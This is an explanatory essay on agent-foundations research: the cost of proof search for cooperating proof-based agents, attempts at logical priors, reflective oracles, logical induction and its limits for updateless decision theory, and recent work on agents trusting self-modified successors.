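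### What the search costs

Critch and colleagues wrote out the search as a program that goes through all strings of printable characters, shortest first, and checks whether each is a proof. Python has 100 printable characters, so each extra character multiplies the number of strings by 100.

A proof can't be shorter than the statement it proves. For the agent CUPOD_k, the statement "my opponent defects against me" is written `opp(CUPOD_k.source) == D`, which has 24 characters. A program that checks strings in order of length would go through about 10⁴⁶ shorter strings before reaching the first one of that length. At 10¹⁸ strings per second, this would take 10²⁸ seconds, or about 23 billion times the age of the universe. The search would then have reached only strings long enough to state the claim, and the proof itself would be much longer.

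Nobody has proved that the search must take this long. A computer can check a proof in polynomial time, so if P equalled NP, it could also find proofs of up to k symbols in time polynomial in k. No polynomial-time method is known, and most researchers believe none exists.

Critch's theorem holds whatever order DupocBots search proofs in, so the search doesn't have to be alphabetical. If two DupocBots both start with the proof that they cooperate, they finish in a fraction of a second. Critch and colleagues conjectured that DupocBots using the heuristic search of an existing proof assistant could cooperate on an ordinary computer. They also asked how far the two programs could differ before cooperation failed. Duclaux and colleagues settled several of the problems on the same list, but not this one.

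Modern provers have made it much easier to prove theorems about these agents, such as those in the Lean library of Duclaux and colleagues. But the programs in that library never run their searches, because completing one is impractical. The researchers instead proved what each search would find.

Better provers mainly speed up searches that succeed. To act on a failed search, an agent has to check every candidate proof or prove some other way that the search will fail. This is easy against DefectBot, because if the theory is sound, a proof that the opponent defects rules out any proof that it cooperates. The chicken rule is the worst case, because if PA is consistent, its search never finds a proof and the agent always has to run the full search.

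Replacing that check with a heuristic search weakens the guarantee. The agent might find a proof of a wrong payoff for an action but miss the proof that it won't take that action, and so act on the wrong payoff. DupocBot avoids this problem because it cooperates only when it has found a valid proof. If its prover misses some proofs, it may defect when it could have cooperated, but it can't be exploited as a result.

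## Why researchers turned to probabilistic reasoning about mathematics

A proof search sorts statements into proved, refuted and unsettled, and it treats all the unsettled ones alike. It makes no distinction between a claim that some distant digit of pi is a 7 and a conjecture that has passed every test for a century. From 2012 on, some of the people who had built the proof-based agents tried to give them degrees of belief about unsettled statements.

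### The complaints about proof search

A proof-based agent has no estimate of an action's payoff unless it can prove one. Slepnev's oracle agent gives up when its theory proves no payoff for some action, and modal UDT, when it finds no proof, takes a default action chosen by its programmer. Fallenstein worried in 2012 that programs that rewrite themselves would often find no proof, because they work at the edge of what their theories can prove. In 2014, Soares and Fallenstein made the objection more general. The agent identifies the best policy only if some proof connects that policy with a good outcome, and there may be no such proof when other agents are searching for proofs about the agent. The optimality theorem answers part of this objection, because PA+n settles any fair problem once n is large enough, but it doesn't help against predictors that search for proofs.

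Soares and Fallenstein also saw chance as a problem for proof search, but when the odds are known, U() can return the average payoff, as it does in counterfactual mugging. Proof search has more trouble when the odds are unknown because nobody has done the calculation. For example, an opponent in a Prisoner's Dilemma might rely on a rough model of the agent. Whether that model predicts the agent correctly is a mathematical fact about two programs, and an agent that can't work it out in time needs a degree of belief about it. Researchers call uncertainty about such facts logical uncertainty. Fallenstein suspected that an agent without consistent probabilities for them would accept a series of bets that guaranteed it a loss.

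Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow uncertainty about a mathematical fact that a reasoner could calculate but hasn't. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with the 87,653rd digit of pi. If the digit is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is a 7, because every true statement about the digit follows from arithmetic. The laws of probability make a statement at least as probable as anything that implies it, so a reasoner who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must also be certain of the digit, without having calculated it. The statistician I. J. Good had noticed this problem by 1950.

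Proofs can also give a wrong answer to "what if I did otherwise?" For example, when a proof search evaluates Soares and Fallenstein's program that always returns Low, a spurious proof can lead the search to recommend Med over High. The algorithm mostly avoids this error when it reasons about itself. Soares and Fallenstein also asked how complicated a program has to be before it makes sense to ask what would happen if it did otherwise, and whether a rock with the word "Low" written on it is an agent. They had no probabilistic remedy, but in their shorter paper on counterpossibles they thought it plausible that a theory of logical uncertainty would shed some light on the problem.

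Better reasoning also hurts agents in some cases, such as Agent Simulates Predictor and the game in which the human writes 9. Degrees of belief alone don't solve this, since an agent that is 99% sure the human has written 9 still does best by writing 1. It would help if the agent chose its policy before working out what the human does, and an agent that leaves a fact uncalculated needs to assign weights to the possible answers. These cases are therefore an argument for being updateless about mathematics, and they support probability only indirectly.

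The need for an oracle was a weaker reason for this shift than it looks. Soares and Fallenstein accepted it because they wanted a definition of the best choice, not a program to run, and agents with a limited proof search don't need an oracle.

Another motive was self-trust, as *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) recounts. A proof-based agent that builds a successor with the same axioms would like to prove that whatever the successor proves is true. By Löb's theorem, it can prove this only for statements that it can already prove. Dai suggested in 2012 that logical uncertainty might avoid this obstacle, though Fallenstein was sceptical. In 2013, Stuart Armstrong pointed out that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, but he did not show that a probabilistic agent would trust its successors.

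Lastly, an agent that relies on proof search doesn't learn from experience. After proving a million statements of the same form, it is no closer to accepting the next one. The work on logical induction contrasts learning with slow deduction in general, and applying that contrast to proof-based agents is an easy inference.

### First attempts at a prior over mathematics

Dai's 2009 proposal left its "mathematical intuition subroutine" unspecified, and in 2012 several people tried to supply one. Abram Demski's *Logical Prior Probability* (2012) defined a probability distribution over theories and showed that a program can approximate it. Fallenstein built a complete decision algorithm.

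1. Take all the sentences of PA up to some enormous length. A "logical world" marks each of them as true or false.
2. Go through a far larger but still finite number of PA's theorems, and discard every world that one of them refutes.
3. Give the remaining worlds equal weight. The probability of a sentence is the share of worlds that mark it true.
4. For each policy, find the probability that the agent follows it. If this is zero for some policy, follow that policy at once.
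5. Otherwise, calculate the expected payoff of each policy, given that the agent follows it, and choose the highest.

Step 4 is the chicken rule, with probability zero in place of a refutation. If PA is sound, one of the remaining worlds marks every sentence correctly, so the policy the agent actually follows always has positive probability and the rule never fires. Since the rule never fires, every policy the agent considers has positive probability, and the conditional expectations in step 5 are well defined. The algorithm also halts, because it contains no unlimited search.

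A reader asked whether the probabilities converge as the number of theorems grows. Fallenstein answered that they do if the sentence length stays fixed, but that in the limit every policy except the one the agent follows has probability zero, because PA can trace the agent's finished run. The algorithm therefore depends on stopping early, as Slepnev's 2010 agent depended on not finding the long proof of its own action. Another reader objected that the model hides the hard problem of how beliefs based on short proofs should give way to the certainties of long ones. Fallenstein had chosen equal weights for lack of a better idea, and said the aim was only to understand what maximizing expected payoff under logical uncertainty could mean.

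Slepnev concluded in *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* that an agent might have to keep its initial beliefs about mathematics forever, and he asked what a formal "logical prior" could look like. At a MIRI workshop in September 2013, he and Christiano discussed three answers, which he described in *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop*.

The first attempt started from a method that Fallenstein and Christiano already had for choosing a consistent theory at random. The method begins with no axioms and considers every sentence in turn. If the theory so far proves or refutes the sentence, the method moves on. Otherwise, it tosses a coin to decide whether to add the sentence or its negation. To represent ignorance about a digit of pi, the prior must also include theories that are inconsistent but have no short proof of a contradiction, so the group relaxed the test to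 exclude only short contradictions. This failed because the process can get stuck at a sentence where adding the sentence and adding its negation would each create a short contradiction.

The second answer gave each theory a score, the chance that it passes a randomly chosen consistency check. A statement's score was the highest score of any theory containing it, and "A would lead to B" counted as true if "A and B" scored as high as A alone. But PA stays consistent whether one adds the statement that PA is consistent or the statement that it is inconsistent, so by this definition PA would lead to both.

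Slepnev counted the third answer as a success. In it, the agent draws valid proofs at random, with shorter ones more likely. To find the probability that action 1 leads to a payoff of 10, it looks only at proofs of statements that begin "A() = 1 implies U() =" and takes the share that end in 10. The method works even in an inconsistent theory, because the agent samples only finitely many proofs. The programmer can therefore give weight to both "PA plus the digit is even" and "PA plus the digit is odd", although one of them is inconsistent. The agent then uses an idea of Dai's and chooses which program to run next instead of choosing an action directly. With a suitable prior, it pays in counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi but still calculates the digit when someone offers a plain bet on it.

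The method's weak point is that it relies on proof length. It assumes that genuine proofs are short and spurious ones are long, because spurious proofs usually simulate the agent first. Slepnev's own objection to an earlier filter based on proof length seems to apply here too, and the later counterexamples to Garrabrant's conjecture are further evidence against the method.

Other proposals focused on beliefs and left decisions for later. *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics* (Hahn, 2013), which came out of a December workshop, describes a mathematician with finite memory who holds only some sentences in mind at once. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* describes a change to Demski's prior that draws random programs instead of random sentences. By February 2015, a workshop group was comparing priors against a list of eight desirable properties (Eisenstat, 2015, *Notes for the next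 MIRIxUW workshop*). Eisenstat wanted to add properties about logical counterfactuals because decision theory needs such counterfactuals.

### Reflective oracles

A different line of work kept the oracle but made it probabilistic. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "does this program return 1 with probability greater than p?", where the program may toss coins and consult the same oracle. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random. This avoids the paradox of a program that queries the oracle about itself and does the opposite. If the program queries whether it returns 1 with probability greater than 1/2, the oracle can answer yes or no with equal probability, and the program then returns 1 exactly half the time, which is consistent with a random answer.

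Agents that use such an oracle to predict each other and maximize their payoffs play a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which nobody gains by changing their own strategy alone. As in standard game theory, such an agent defects against a copy of itself in the Prisoner's Dilemma. To get the updateless answer, one proposal changed how the agent evaluates its actions. In Newcomb's problem, suppose the agent's choice and the prediction both come from asking the oracle the same question. The agent overrides the oracle's answer, first with "one box" and then with "both", and simulates the world each time. The override changes the choice and the prediction together, so the agent takes one box.

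The method fails if the predictor asks the question in a slightly different way, for example about the program that calls the oracle instead of the calculation underneath. The override then doesn't change the prediction, and the agent takes both boxes. Replacing visible calls to A() with constants failed for the same reason. Proof search handles this case because it can prove that the two questions have the same answer. Overriding every connected answer at once may be impossible, because a reflective oracle with the required answers may not exist. For example, no such oracle can report that a program returns 0 if the program always returns 1.

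### How a logical inductor sets its prices

By 2016 the list of desirable properties had grown to seventeen. Garrabrant and colleagues designed their algorithm to meet only two of them: a program can calculate the beliefs, and nobody can exploit them in practice. They proved that ten others follow. They started from an old argument that beliefs are irrational if a clever bookmaker can exploit them. That argument assumes the bookmaker knows every logical truth, so only a perfect mathematician is safe. Garrabrant and colleagues instead considered only bookmakers with limited computing power.

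A logical inductor is a sequence of price lists, one for each day. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of $0.30 represents 30% confidence that the sentence is true. Each day, a slow theorem prover proves a few more sentences. Traders buy and sell the shares. On each day n, a trader produces a rule for how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell, depending on the prices. The time it takes to produce the rule must grow no faster than some fixed power of n.

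A trader's holdings have a possible value for each way of marking sentences true or false that is consistent, by propositional logic alone, with what the prover has established so far. A trader exploits the market if the possible value of its holdings grows without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. A market is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it.

The main theorem states that a computer can calculate such prices. The trading rules have to be continuous, meaning that a small change in price causes only a small change in the order. A trader that buys a sentence when its price is low and sells when it is high then makes no trade at some price in between. Roughly, each day's calculation merges a growing number of traders into one and sets prices at which the merged trader would neither buy nor sell.

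Each property of a logical inductor holds because a trader could profit if it failed. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) sketch several of these arguments in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*. If the price of a sentence swung up and down forever, a trader could buy low and sell high without limit, so every price must settle. If a program quickly generates statements that are all theorems, a trader could buy each one while its price is low and wait for the prover to reach it, so the market must come to price new statements from this program near 1, however long their proofs are. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to how G. H. Hardy came to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of them. If no efficient method predicts the digits of pi, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" tends to 0.10 for large n.

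### What it can do that proof search cannot

Many of the difficulties for proof-based agents came from failed searches. PA can't prove its own consistency, and a bounded agent may need a very long proof to show that another program's search finds nothing. A logical inductor learns to assign low probability to such searches succeeding. For any quickly generated sequence of programs that never halt, and any computable time limit, the probability it assigns to "the nth program halts within its time limit" tends to zero. If PA is consistent, the probability that a search for a contradiction finds one within any specified limit therefore also tends to zero. The probability of "PA is consistent" converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1, because PA neither proves it nor, if PA is sound, refutes it.

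The bounded PrudentBot lacks this kind of belief when it has to establish that its opponent's search failed. A PrudentBot built from an inductor might still not cooperate, because its beliefs would be accurate only in the long run. It would also lose its guarantee against exploitation.

Self-reference also causes fewer problems for prices than for proofs. Gödel's lemma yields a sentence that is true exactly when its own price on day n is below 0.50. If the price were clearly below 0.50, the sentence would be true and the price too low. If it were clearly above, the sentence would be false and the price too high. For a sequence of such sentences, the prices converge to 0.50. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to a friend with a brain scanner asking how confident you are that, at ten tomorrow, you'll be less than 80% confident of this same claim.

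Prices also provide a weak substitute for the statement "whatever I prove is true". Roughly, if an inductor gets slightly blurred information that its later price for a sentence will be above p, then in the long run its present price given that information is at least p. The theorem blurs the information because the exact version fails for the sentence "my later price for this sentence is below p", which is false if the later price is above p.

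Garrabrant and colleagues called their algorithm theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical. It wastes computing resources, it has poor bounds on how long its guarantees take to apply, and nothing in it directs computation towards the questions that matter for a decision. It also cannot come to believe every true statement of the form "every number has property P" just by checking more and more cases, and no computable method can do this while having the other properties they wanted.

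### Actions the agent does not take

An agent needs a rule for turning its beliefs into a choice, and the natural one is to rate each action by its expected payoff given that the agent takes it. Soares and Fallenstein had already asked what this expectation means for actions a deterministic agent doesn't take, since those actions have probability zero.

An inductor avoids prices of exactly zero for a while, but low prices are nearly as bad. Suppose that in the 5-and-10 problem the price of "the agent takes the 10" is 0.001, and the price of "the agent takes the 10 and receives 10" is 0.0001. Dividing the second by the first gives a 10% chance of receiving 10 dollars if the agent takes the 10. If the agent expects to receive nothing otherwise, taking the 10 has an expected value of 1 dollar, so it takes the 5. The low price of taking the 10 then turns out to be accurate, because the agent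 didn't take it.

The code of U() makes the payoff certain, so the second price ought to equal the first. But a trader who notices the error earns less than a tenth of a cent per share. The theorems guarantee that such errors shrink over time, but not that they shrink faster than the price of an action the agent never takes. This mispricing is a spurious belief, the counterpart of a spurious proof, and it follows from the way the market works. Occasional random actions would keep the action's price up, but Slepnev had already found that they cause trouble in Newcomb's problem.

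A second difficulty remains even when no price is close to zero. Suppose you guess heads and a coin lands tails. Had you guessed tails, the coin would presumably still have landed tails. But if you hold fixed the fact that your guess and the coin differ, the coin would have landed heads. For physical coins, we know which fact to hold fixed because we know what causes what. Logical induction assigns probabilities to combinations of mathematical facts but doesn't provide this causal knowledge. Garrabrant and colleagues themselves thought it unclear whether inductors have good beliefs about impossible suppositions.

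Philosophers doubt that there is a good account of what it means to suppose that a program returns something it doesn't. *On Functional Decision Theory*, by Schwarz, reviews a later relative of UDT, but its objections apply widely. When mathematicians suppose that there is a largest prime, they accept whatever follows, including a contradiction. If we treated a program's false output the same way, every statement would follow. If we instead stay certain of arithmetic while supposing the false output, we are certain of axioms that refute the supposition, which breaks the laws of probability. Schwarz also asked whether, when we suppose that a theory gives a different answer in one problem, we may hold its answers to other problems fixed. The objection about probability is weaker against a logical inductor than against a perfect reasoner, because the inductor's prices obey the laws of probability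 exactly only in the limit. The other two objections still apply.

### The case for exact models

While this work was under way, Fallenstein defended the older style of research, arguing that a fully specified toy model lets people prove or compute what an agent does. It also exposes hidden assumptions, such as the need for a problem to be fair. Someone who reasons with undefined "logical expectations" can argue about what an agent would do but can't prove it.

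A Haskell program exposed a mistake in a whiteboard proof about Newcomb's problem, and two small programs refuted LaVictoire's conjecture about strong predictors. Researchers could discover that modal UDT fails in particular cases because its behaviour in each case is definite. Logical induction is also exact mathematics with full proofs, but its theorems describe the long run. They don't determine which boxes an agent would take on day 100, because an inductor's early prices can be almost anything.

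Proof search uses only what it can prove, but it finds disguised copies of the agent without help and, with a chicken rule, gives each action the payoff that the code assigns to it in simple problems. Conditional probabilities guarantee neither result. The older models therefore still work as a test, because a probabilistic decision theory that fails the 5-and-10 problem does worse than they do.

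### Where the question stands

*Understanding Trust* combines the two lines of research. Demski and colleagues study when an agent would choose not to change itself, and they say that a property "tiles" if an agent that has it would choose to keep it. Their first theorem concerns the version of UDT that chooses a whole policy at once. Every policy that includes a change to the agent's own code has a counterpart that behaves the same way without the change. If payoffs depend only on outward behaviour, the two policies are equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. The assumption about payoffs plays the same role as fairness in Fallenstein's theorem.

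They found this result unsatisfying, because an agent that fixes everything in advance never has to trust a later self whose choices it can't foresee. Their more ambitious theorem covers the version of UDT that chooses each action separately. This agent knows the rule by which it will later choose, but not the choices themselves. The theorem needs strong assumptions, including limits on what a self-modification can change. The agent must also expect its later maximization to achieve at least the value of the best combination of actions. The paper compares this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before knowing which move it is.

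These theorems don't account for the resources that thinking uses. When Demski and colleagues consider those resources, they start from logical induction and conclude that it doesn't support a suitable version of UDT. Demski and Martín Soto had built a version in 2023 with extra conditions, but Demski and colleagues call it "not a very good one", and it did not lead to a theorem about trust.

The first obstacle is choosing a prior, because UDT acts on the beliefs it held before any observation, and an inductor's earliest beliefs are close to arbitrary. Slepnev's idea of a prior inherited from less capable creators has the same problem, because someone has to decide which early beliefs the agent should act on.

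Demski and colleagues illustrate what they want with a variant of counterfactual mugging in which the predictor's coin has an unknown bias and the agent first watches some practice tosses. The predictor asks the agent to pay 10 on heads, and gives it 100 on tails if it would have paid on heads.

- If the predictor considers what the agent would do after seeing those same tosses, the agent should use them to estimate the bias. It should pay if the chance of heads is below 10/11.
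- If the predictor averages over all the tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore them and pay.

A good updateless agent uses its evidence exactly when the predictor uses that evidence in its reasoning. Researchers would like an agent to treat its own calculations the same way, so that it can recover from a bad prior whenever updating loses nothing.

This requires knowing what counts as an observation when the agent is only thinking. Demski and colleagues suggest using the agent's entire list of beliefs at a given time, so that policies map such lists to actions. But a sentence that describes the whole list is longer than any sentence the inductor has priced so far, so the inductor can't assign a probability to reaching those beliefs. Sam Eisenstat proposed a modified version, Bayesian logical induction, which extends the prices to these long sentences and lets the inductor's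 changes in belief count as ordinary learning from evidence. Demski and colleagues conjecture that a few more conditions of this sort would be enough for a theorem about trust, but they describe the ideas as preliminary.

LessWrong's reference page on UDT still describes logical uncertainty as an area that nobody has properly formalized. The work continues, and the page lists Cole Wyeth's "Pitfalls of Building UDT Agents" (July 2025) and Demski's "Geometric UDT" (November 2025) and "Coherent Care" (February 2026). But MIRI, whose workshops and reports produced much of this research, announced at the start of 2024 that it would prioritize policy and public communication over technical research.
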